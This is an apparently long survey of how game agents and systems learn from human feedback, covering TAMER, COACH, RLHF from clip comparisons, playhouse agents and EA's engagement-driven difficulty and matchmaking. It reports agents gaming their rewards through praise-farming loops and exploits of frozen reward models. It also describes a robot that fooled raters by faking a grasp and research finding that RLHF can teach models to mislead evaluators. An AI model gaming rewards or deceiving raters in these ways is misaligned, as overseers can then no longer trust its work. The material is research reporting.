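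Suppose a trainer is teaching an agent to walk to a door. Each step towards the door earns +1, each step back earns −0.5, and reaching the door ends the episode. When the agent is one step away, it can finish and collect 1. It can also step back, step forward again and repeat this for ever, which is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of going back and forth | Value of finishing |
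|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |

Above a discount factor of about 0.82, the agent does better by looping forever than by reaching the door, because finishing ends the praise. This happens even though each of the trainer's rewards correctly marks a good or bad step. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*.

The trainer could remove this problem by making the punishment for a step back as large as the reward for a step forward, or by giving a large enough reward at the door. That reward would have to exceed 2.1 with γ at 0.9, and 24.6 with γ at 0.99. A more lenient trainer would make the problem worse. If steps back earned 0 instead of −0.5, going back and forth would be worth 1.7 even at Sophie's discount factor of 0.75.

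Earlier researchers had mostly used low discount factors without saying why. Knox and Stone found values of 0.75 for Sophie and 0.7 for Cobot, whereas programs that learn from a game's own score rarely use less than 0.9. They ran two experiments to test whether the discount factor mattered.

The first study reused the reward models of the 19 people who had trained *Mountain Car* agents. New agents learned from each model at various discount factors. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 1 all of them did. The agents collected more predicted reward as they did worse at the task. But these people had trained agents that ignored future reward, and they might have rewarded a planning agent differently.

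In the second experiment, each person therefore trained the kind of agent being tested. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The robot could plan nearly perfectly from the rewards it had received so far. Its success fell as the discount factor rose. After training, the rewards of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Some people adapted to the planning robot, and at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward. But half of all the trainers who mainly punished left at least one positive circuit.

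Making every reward negative would remove these circuits, but it would give the agent a reason to end the game in any way it could, even by failing, because that would stop the punishment. An agent might also do best by avoiding judgement, as a coding assistant later learned to do.

Knox and Stone found a better remedy for the maze, which was to have the robot's learning program treat the return to the start, after the robot reached the water, as another step in one continuous task. Reaching the goal then led to more opportunities for praise. In the door example, suppose every step of the correct route earns +1 and the door leads straight back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeatedly finishing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while going back and forth is still worth only 2.1.

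With this change, trainers succeeded about equally often at all discount factors below 1. The planning robots also did better when the researchers blocked the usual route. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. A robot that had learned only which way to turn in each square had learned nothing that would lead it to a detour.

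This success depended on a maze small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square many times a second. When the planner mostly considered nearby squares, as it would have to in a larger game, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. The robot tended to stay where it was because nearby squares had already received praise, while distant ones still had a value of 0. Changing how the task ends therefore does not solve the problem in a large game.

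### Praise for getting better

Knox and Stone built TAMER on the assumption that a trainer's reward depends only on the act and the situation. They suspected this was not quite true, because people probably raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. The researchers showed one group a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares. A second group saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the best route. After two runs, every dog took the same detour, and the researchers compared how participants reacted to its first step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

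| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had been watching the dog behave badly mildly approved of the detour, and the rest disapproved. A reward model that ignored the dog's earlier behavior would average these reactions and match neither group's.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

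A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return if the agent carries on as usual from situation s. Suppose an agent has three possible actions worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If it always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of +0.5. Once it always takes the best, the same middle action has an advantage of −0.5, and the best action has an advantage of 0 because taking it is no longer an improvement. This gives another explanation of why Cobot's contented users fell silent, without assuming that they had become bored.

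The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When a dog that had always taken the detour took it again, it did no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was 0. Yet participants who saw this dog gave clearly negative feedback, no milder than the feedback from those whose good dog had got worse. They may have been impatient with a dog that was not improving. Individual reactions also varied widely.

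The learning program that came out of this work, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f is the trainer's feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Any positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and any negative feedback makes it less likely, while silence changes nothing. If people's feedback does match the advantage, the program settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

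Praise can make a TAMER agent stop doing what it was praised for. Suppose a trainer has taught an agent to stay still by pressing the reward key rapidly, and the agent's predicted reward is 5 for staying and 3 for moving. The trainer later gives a single reward of 1 for staying. Because this is less than predicted, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If the prediction moves 60% of the way towards the new value, it falls to 2.6, which is below the 3 for moving, so the agent starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure on a real robot.

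They also compared the two programs on the robot, a small wheeled machine with a camera, by teaching it five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed the two that the trainer taught in stages. In one of those, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. COACH could spread that reward over several minutes of past behaviour, whereas TAMER credited only the last fraction of a second. The only trainer was a co-author who chose methods that suited COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well ordinary players could train either program.

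### Reward as a message

Positive circuits may also arise because people never meant their rewards as something to collect. A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet may expect the child to think "that was the right thing to do" rather than "this is a good way to get sweets". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues designed a series of experiments to distinguish these two uses of reward.

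Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged one move by each of 24 dogs, giving feedback that ranged from a shock to a few treats. The researchers then checked whether a dog could gain net reward by repeatedly walking in a loop. To avoid assuming how much praise offsets a scolding, they also asked participants which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like. By participants' own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating.

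People might have corrected this if they had seen the consequences. In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned from their feedback, and the dogs used one of several learning programs. Some tried to collect as much reward as possible. Others treated rewards as evidence about what the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(h | π*) P(π*)

Here π* is a possible target behaviour, h is the feedback so far, and P(π*) is how likely that target seemed beforehand. Suppose a dog can go up or right, considers each equally likely to be correct, and expects trainers to praise correct moves 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. One word of praise for going up raises the probability that up is correct from 50% to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. Further praise makes the dog more certain, but the dog gains nothing by going back to get more.

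Trainers taught all the dogs to stay on the path, but could reliably teach the complete task only to those that treated rewards as evidence. The dogs that collected rewards tended to wander along the path, picking up praise without entering the house. Simulated trainers taught every type of dog the complete task by giving a large reward for entering the house and none for steps along the way, but human trainers kept praising the intermediate steps. They gave no less praise to dogs that exploited it, and slightly more to those that planned ahead. The researchers repeated the experiment with dogs that never made random moves, which should have been easier to understand, and again found little sign that trainers adjusted.

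This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because these trainers could watch their method fail. It seems to conflict with the maze experiment by Knox and Stone, in which people who trained far-sighted robots gave more punishment. The task or the time people spent on it may explain the difference. But the maze trainers also usually left at least one positive circuit, so both experiments suggest that designers should not rely on trainers to fix the problem.

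People did not always mean their feedback the way the program was designed to interpret it. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first experiment by their pattern of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded mainly to where the dog ended up, so they praised it for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. A program that treated this praise as a sign of the best move would be wrong. Perhaps these people wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

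Mark Ho and Michael Littman worked on both these experiments and COACH, but the two accounts make somewhat different predictions. Praise should disappear once the dog has mastered the task if it measures improvement, but it can continue if it means "correct". In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, a dog performed perfectly for seven straight days. Praise for the intermediate steps fell steadily but was still about 0.4 on a scale where 1 meant treats, so trainers seem to do some of both. The total reward for walking a loop through the garden was no longer clearly above zero on the day after those seven days.

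People also seem to interpret punishment this way when they see others receive it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Agents that draw out more feedback

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that people training TAMER agents give plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Several researchers therefore tried changing the agent's behaviour to keep trainers involved.

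Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), describes an experiment in which the agent deliberately misbehaved at certain times, which could bring back some of the feedback that trainers had stopped giving. In another experiment, Knox led some people to believe they were teaching an agent and others to believe they were criticising a fixed performance, and both groups gave much the same feedback. So people seem to react more to what the agent is visibly doing than to whether they think it can learn. Deliberate mistakes would suit a commercial game poorly, since players would have to put up with a worse character while training it.

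Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tested two displays for trainers, one showing the agent's past performance and the other showing how uncertain it was about its actions. Both kept people training for longer and drew more feedback than an agent without a display. The uncertainty display drew the most feedback but led to worse agents, while the performance display led to substantially better ones.

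A designer who judged the displays by how much feedback people gave would therefore have chosen the wrong one. One possible reason is that people direct their effort towards whatever the display shows them. Someone watching a performance score will try to raise it, while someone watching an uncertainty meter may spend time making the agent more certain about moves that hardly matter.

Competition is another way to hold trainers' attention. Li and colleagues report that telling people how their agent ranks against other trainers' agents can greatly affect their engagement. Cobot's list of favourite playmates had a similar effect in LambdaMOO. In a training game, a ranking based on agents' performance at least rewards people for teaching their agents properly, unlike one based on how often people press the button.

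### Noisy ratings and crowds of trainers

More recent work has moved to games in which the agent sees raw images and people give feedback continuously. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues had people rate an agent by moving a pointer along a scale while they watched it play. The program turned these ratings into rewards, and a second model learned to imitate them so that it could keep rating the agent after the trainer left. In a study with 50 people, ten minutes of feedback raised the agent's success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of program without feedback.

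This gives the agent much more information than occasional button presses, but it again treats ratings as reward to maximise. The imitation model also has a problem if the rater's standards rise during training. A rating of 0.6 in the first minute might mean "better than before", while 0.4 in the ninth minute might describe much better play. A model fitted to both would rate the early behaviour higher.

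Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) removes most of the drift in a trainer's standards by comparing ratings only within short periods, when those standards have little time to change. If the trainer rated one stretch of play higher than another a few moments later, the program records a preference for the first. It discards pairs whose ratings are too close, then fits a reward model to the remaining comparisons. A second version combined the reward models of many trainers by voting. Both versions beat programs that used the raw ratings across three games, and the voting version also beat detailed reward rules written by experts.

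Voting gives each trainer's model the same influence, but some trainers may be careless or hostile. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how reliable each person is and weight their feedback accordingly. Their method builds on an earlier formula in which a trainer's feedback changes the relative probability of an action by a factor of

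(C / (1 − C))^Δ

C is the probability that the trainer gives the correct feedback, and Δ is the number of positive judgements of an action minus the number of negative ones. If C is 0.8, two more approvals than disapprovals make the action 16 times as likely relative to an unrated one. If C is 0.5, the feedback is no better than chance, so the approvals have no effect. If C is 0.2, the trainer is usually wrong, so the same approvals make the action one-sixteenth as likely. Feedback from a persistent troll can therefore be useful, provided that the program has correctly identified the troll.

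The program also requests feedback only on the actions for which it is most uncertain. Unlike the uncertainty display in the study by Li and colleagues, this spares people from deciding where to direct their effort. In tests on small games, including *Pacman*, and on a simulated task of controlling blood glucose, Erskine and colleagues found that agents learned faster in most cases. But another program supplied all the feedback, with errors added, so the tests provide little evidence about real trainers who tire, raise their standards or praise a bowl on a shelf.

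The formula also assumes that each situation has a correct action, which is reasonable when everyone wants the agent to get through a maze. But in LambdaMOO, some users loved roll calls and others punished the agent for them, and neither group was wrong. A program that estimated users' reliability from how much they agreed with everyone else would tend to treat people with unusual tastes as bad trainers and give their feedback less weight, or even reverse it.

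## Reward models learned from preferences in games, 2017–2022

The trainers in most of those experiments had to watch their agents learn. That is practical when an agent learns Tetris in five games, but programs that learn Atari video games from the screen image need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of an agent's play. The researchers trained a reward model on those judgements, as TAMER had done on a smaller scale, and used it to score the rest.

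Raters watched two clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one instead of rewarding single acts. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Rising standards should also affect comparisons less, because a stricter rater can still tell which of two clips is better.

On simulated robots, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. But raters took longer to judge longer clips, so the researchers used the shortest ones that people could understand without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

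### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model gives each moment of play a predicted reward. Adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, R. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952, turns two totals into the chance that a rater prefers clip 1:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73%. Only the difference counts, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer. Elo ratings in chess work similarly.

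The program fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices more probable. The error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the rater chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the rater chose clip 2, so a less probable choice changes the model more. A tie counts half towards each clip, and the program discards pairs the rater could not compare.

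Raters sometimes press the wrong key, and one mistake on an obvious pair could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If the model's total reward for one clip is ten points higher than for the other, a rater who picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake adds about 3 to the training loss instead of 10.

A comparison between two clips doesn't show which moment made one better, or how much better it was. The reward model has to learn which moments matter from many comparisons. If clips in which an enemy ship explodes usually win, for instance, it can learn to reward the explosion. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, their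 reward models failed to capture how much more rescuing a full load of divers was worth than shooting enemies.

Training repeats a cycle of three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent plays, and a standard reinforcement learning program trains it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this play and shows them to a rater.
3. The system refits the reward model to the growing set of comparisons, and the agent continues learning from the new version.

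In the Atari experiments, raters made 500 comparisons before the agent began learning, then made them less and less often as it improved. The later comparisons were on-policy data because they covered the agent's recent behavior.

### Robots and Atari games

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for the Atari games, instructions to play for five minutes before judging. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

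Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where raters made about 5,500 comparisons per game. The agents improved at most games but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

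In the racing game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any points to learn from. Raters favoured clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. This sort of encouragement helped here, though it had sent the virtual dogs wandering along the path.

The agents also planned much further ahead than TAMER. They used discount factors of 0.99 and above, at which nearly all of Knox and Stone's *Mountain Car* agents had failed. One possible reason is that Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from their agents, so finishing a game did not end the reward. They did this to stop agents from inferring the task from when a game ended, but Knox and Stone had used much the same remedy in their maze.

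The method could also teach behaviour that had no score. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Human feedback was also no longer much more expensive than the rest of the training. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

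### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons had to continue throughout training by gathering all of them at the start. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so careless raters did not cause the results. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips showed an untrained agent's play, and the reward model had learned only part of what mattered in the game.

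Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model could safely be left unchanged after training. They used nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, and their agents began by imitating an expert player. They then took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. One might expect the new agent to learn more easily, since it had a good reward model from the beginning.

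Training new agents on a fixed reward model did not help significantly in any game. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. They had found behaviour that the model overrated, which is feedback gaming directed at a reward model instead of a person. As a result, their predicted reward rose while their actual scores collapsed.

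One weakness that agents could exploit was poorly timed reward. For example, a model might give 1 for picking up a key, but also 0.3 for each step spent next to it, because picking it up usually follows. An agent that stands beside the key for ten steps would then collect 3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a rater would prefer a clip of this to one of the agent picking up the key. A real rater who saw both clips would choose the one where the agent picks up the key, and unless the model was frozen, the large error would push it towards valuing the key and not the waiting.

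Raters can correct an exploit only after they see it, so some exploitation happens before the correction. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random. If an agent spent 2% of its time beside the key, 100 comparisons (200 clips) would include about four clips of it there. They saw scores fall temporarily while predicted reward rose, but found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

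In most of these experiments, a program compared the clips by their true score. When contractors compared them instead, their own preferences affected the labels. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. They also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. More comparisons of the same kind would average out these errors, but the reward model would also learn the contractors' preferences more accurately.

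### Errors that raters cannot see

OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved.

More comparisons would not have corrected this, even if every clip had come from the latest version of the robot. Raters would have kept choosing the false grasp and strengthening it, much as simulated users who could not see that a booking had failed strengthened false reports of success by approving them. Fresh on-policy feedback corrects only the errors that raters can see. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth and see that the grasp was false.

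### The playhouse agents

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that DeepMind trained to follow whatever instructions people gave them in a three-dimensional toy house. The agents could move about, handle objects and chat. A person might ask one to put a tissue roll in the bathtub or say what colour something was, and no game score could cover all such requests.

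The agents started by imitating recordings of people playing together, because an untrained agent moves randomly and talks nonsense, which gives people little to judge. People then gave the agents instructions, and raters watched recordings of some of these sessions and marked moments when an agent made progress or went wrong, such as picking up the right object or dropping it. They made about 14 marks per five-minute episode and 5.1 million in total.

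Raters could not easily compare clips from two sessions here, since one session might be about stacking blocks and another about counting chairs. Abramson and colleagues instead compared two moments in the same session. Their reward model estimated a utility U for each moment, meaning how well the session had gone so far. If there were only positive marks between two moments, they trained the model to score the later one higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula with U in place of R. If there were only negative marks, they trained it to score the earlier one higher. They skipped pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

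The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

r = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

Rewarding the agent for changes in utility helps prevent the loops in which earlier agents repeated actions to collect praise. If walking towards a door raises the utility from 0 to 1, walking back lowers it to 0, so the round trip earns nothing. This does not rule out such loops completely, because the model judged the whole session so far and might have rated the same position differently on a second visit.

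The new agents practised with instructions replayed from old sessions instead of with live people. They responded freely, and the reward model scored their behaviour. They could therefore practise the same request many times, but they could not learn much about conversation because nobody was there to answer their questions. They also continued to imitate human players during this training.

People who then gave the agents live instructions judged them successful 89% of the time, 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. Agents trained only by imitation did significantly worse, and in other tests, more than doubling their size did not close the gap. Using the reward model roughly doubled the success rate on an automatic test of placing one object next to another, but the gains were smaller for answering questions.

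Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on exact, hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on the six tasks but badly on people's requests. Approximate human judgements of a wide range of tasks were more useful than precise rewards for a narrow set.

To see whether repeating the cycle would help, the researchers concentrated on building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, fitted a reward model to the marks and trained a new agent. They then collected 66,000 sessions with that agent and did it again. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the results:

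| Tower builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second round added 15 percentage points. This gain could have come from fresh feedback on the new agent's mistakes or from more data, since the second reward model learned from more than twice as many sessions as the first. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't include an agent trained on the same number of sessions with the original agent. People judged success in these tests, so an error they couldn't see would not have been counted.

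Raters can also see an action without recognising its consequences. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters tend to mark immediate progress and mistakes, which may produce short-sighted agents. For example, an agent might refuse to take apart a badly built tower, even if that were the only way to finish the job, because raters had usually marked removing a block as a mistake.

### Later tests and use in game production

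This method, now usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became standard for language models, and later experiments with them support both halves of the lesson. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a large reward model in place of human raters. Exploitation fell, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some exploitation remained. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each time from the original language model, much as in the tower experiment. On hidden errors, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training raised human approval without necessarily making answers more correct, and that evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers.

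Game companies have tried preference methods, but mostly without collecting preferences from people. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for Microsoft's *Bleeding Edge*, starting from 9,875 hours of recorded play. About 100 comparisons were enough for a reward model to predict over 90% of preferences correctly. But a program made the comparisons, mainly by checking which of three launch pads the agent had reached, which is much easier to judge than whether a character is fun.

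In *TROFI* (2025), Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts learned rewards from recordings, again ranked by a program, and used them to train an agent without letting it play. The agent scored 34.5 in their 3D game, compared with 33.8 for imitation. Training with the same reward for every action still produced a score of 33.1, so this test shows little about the value of the rankings.

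The company's work on *EA SPORTS FC 25* and *Battlefield 6* used hand-written rewards. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues report that they could retrain a goalkeeper in two to four hours to correct a weakness that players might exploit, but repeated corrections made it more likely to forget other skills. They consider it an open question whether designers should teach such agents through demonstrations, comparisons or detailed rewards.

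Other researchers are replacing human judges with AI models. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that improves through tasks that Google's Gemini model sets and scores. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) used a language model to adjust a racing agent's rewards based on its results. The agent's success rate rose from 12% to 80% in five rounds, while an agent tuned by a human expert reached 94% in the fourth round and then fell to 26% after one bad adjustment. In *PREFER*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulated playtesters with different tastes, and revised games to suit them. These methods make it easier to get fresh feedback in every round, but the judging model can still miss errors, and simulated playtesters' preferences may differ from those of real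 players.

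## Difficulty and matchmaking tuned on player behaviour, 2017 onwards

Companies that run online games get implicit feedback at almost no cost, because their servers record who keeps playing and who stops. In 2017 researchers at Electronic Arts (EA) published two systems that use this feedback. They train the software that decides how hard the next puzzle will be or who plays against whom, rather than a character in the game. This software still has a policy, and players train it by staying or leaving.

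### Difficulty adjustment at Electronic Arts

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels. Players swap neighbouring items to line up three of the same colour, and must win each level to unlock the next.

The system describes a player's progress with two numbers, the level k and the attempt t. Someone on their fourth try at level 30 is in state (30, 4). From there the player can win and move to (31, 1), lose and try again at (30, 5), or quit, which the researchers defined as not playing for seven days. They used records of past play to measure how many players quit after a win and after a loss in each state.

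The system tries to maximise the number of rounds a player will play before quitting or finishing the game. From any state, the expected number is

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) R(k, t+1)

Here w is the chance of winning the round, c_W is the chance of quitting after a win, and c_L is the chance of quitting after a loss. The 1 represents the current round. The program works backwards from the end of the game, where no rounds remain, so at each step it has already computed the values of both possible next states.

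Suppose players who stay after a win play 40 more rounds on average, and those who stay after a loss play 42, because they still have to beat the current level. If 2% quit after a win and 10% after a loss, the expected number of further rounds is 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 after a win and 0.90 × 42 = 37.8 after a loss, so a system that maximises rounds played should make the level as easy as it can. If only 4% quit after a loss, the expected number after a loss rises to 0.96 × 42 = 40.3, and the system should make the level as hard as it can.

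Because R is linear in w, the answer is always either the easiest or the hardest setting. On the last level it is always the hardest, since winning ends the game and adds no more rounds. Knox and Stone's planning agents avoided the goal for much the same reason. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly so that the system would not rush players to the end by making everything easy, but counting rounds also rewards the system for holding back players who are unlikely to give up.

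The system changes the difficulty by choosing the starting board. Each level had 100 starting arrangements, and on one level players won between 15% and 75% of attempts, depending on the arrangement. The system picks at random among the five most suitable, so that players don't keep getting the same board. Xue and colleagues hid all of this from players because people feel less pride in winning when they notice that the game is helping them. Hiding it also means that players can't object to a deliberately hard board, except by quitting.

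EA measured the effect with an *A/B test*, a live comparison that assigns users at random to different versions. One group got random boards, as before, and the other got boards chosen by the system. The test ran for about six months in three phases.

| Phase | Players with adjusted difficulty | Extra rounds (iOS / Android) | Extra playing time (iOS / Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.4% / 4.5% | 4.4% / 4.8% |
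| 2 | 40% | 7.0% / 7.9% | 7.9% / 9.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 8.0% / 7.3% |

The gains grew after the first phase, when the system had more data on quitting and on the boards. Random assignment and the length of the test make this good evidence that the adjustment kept people playing. The published results include no survey, so they don't show whether players enjoyed the extra rounds.

Spending did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the players the system kept from quitting were the least likely to pay. In other games, difficulty may affect revenue more directly. Netzer and Runge point out in *Personalized games* that free games often sell faster progress, so a harder level can give players a reason to buy. Some publishers still adjust levels by hand using similar data. PocketGamer.biz's *How SayGames uses game analytics to balance difficulty in hybrid puzzle games*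 describes a team that releases levels early and then looks at how often players fail, quit, use boosters and choose to watch adverts.

### Matchmaking that minimises quitting

Online games that pit players against each other usually try to match people of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, asked whether fair matches really keep the most people playing. The name stands for engagement optimised matchmaking. In one of EA's games, the chance that a player would stop for at least a week depended heavily on their last three results:

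| Last three results, latest last | Stopped playing for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players who win after two losses are roughly half as likely to stop playing as those who lose a third time. A third win in a row makes less difference, and players who get one are more likely to stop than players who have just ended a losing streak.

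EOMM uses patterns like these to choose opponents:

1. It estimates each possible pair's chances of winning from their skill ratings.
2. It predicts how likely each player would be to quit after each result.
3. It weights those predictions by the chance of each result and adds up the two players' risks.
4. It chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

The number of ways to pair off players grows from three for four players to about 655 million for 20, so the last step uses a standard algorithm that finds the best set of pairs without checking every possible set.

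Suppose that Ana and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two games, while Carl and Dee are weaker players who have each won their last two. Equal players have a 50% chance of winning, a strong player beats a weaker one 90% of the time, and there are no draws. With the quitting rates above (taking 2.65% for a win after two losses), the fair matches and the uneven ones compare as follows:

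| Matches | Ana's and Ben's risk, each | Carl's and Dee's risk, each | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana v Ben, Carl v Dee | 3.9% | 4.3% | 16.4% |
| Ana v Carl, Ben v Dee | 2.9% | 4.8% | 15.4% |

EOMM would choose the uneven matches. Carl and Dee would then lose nine times out of ten, but their risk of quitting would rise by only half a percentage point, while Ana's and Ben's would fall by one. If the strong players had been winning and the weaker ones losing, the fair matches would have had the lower total risk of quitting. The system doesn't take fairness into account, and gives the likely losses to the players who are least likely to quit because of them.

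Chen and colleagues tested engagement-optimised matchmaking (EOMM) in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-against-one matches by 1.68 million players. They simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for each of several pool sizes and counted how many players would play again within eight hours. With 200 to 500 players waiting, EOMM kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players than matching by skill. With 100 waiting, it kept fewer, possibly because there were too few opponents to choose from.

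The researchers calculate that an average gain of 0.7% would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. That assumes the same gain every round, but the simulation drew a new pool of players each time, so it did not test how people respond to being matched this way repeatedly. They might grow tired of it. A more basic weakness is that the simulation used the same model to predict who would quit and to determine who did. If the model was wrong about how people react to a lopsided match, the results could not show it. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on a frozen reward model exploited its errors, and a live matchmaker could do the same with an inaccurate model of quitting.

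Chen and colleagues' paper is evidence of what such a system would choose, but they don't report that EA used it in a live game. They note that a company could replace quitting with another target, such as time played or spending.

### Loosening skill matching in Call of Duty

Activision, which publishes the shooting game series *Call of Duty*, has tested a related question on live players. *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains that the company's matchmaker gives most weight to connection quality, then waiting time. Skill is one of several other factors, and many experienced players have long wanted it removed.

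In early 2024 Activision loosened the limits on skill differences for half the players of *Modern Warfare III* in North America. The other half kept the normal settings. After a month, the company divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two versions:

| Measure | Effect of looser matching |
|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the most skilled 10% |
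| Quitting during a match | Up for 80%, clearly down only for the top 10% |
| One-sided team matches | Up for everyone |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, up for the top 10% |

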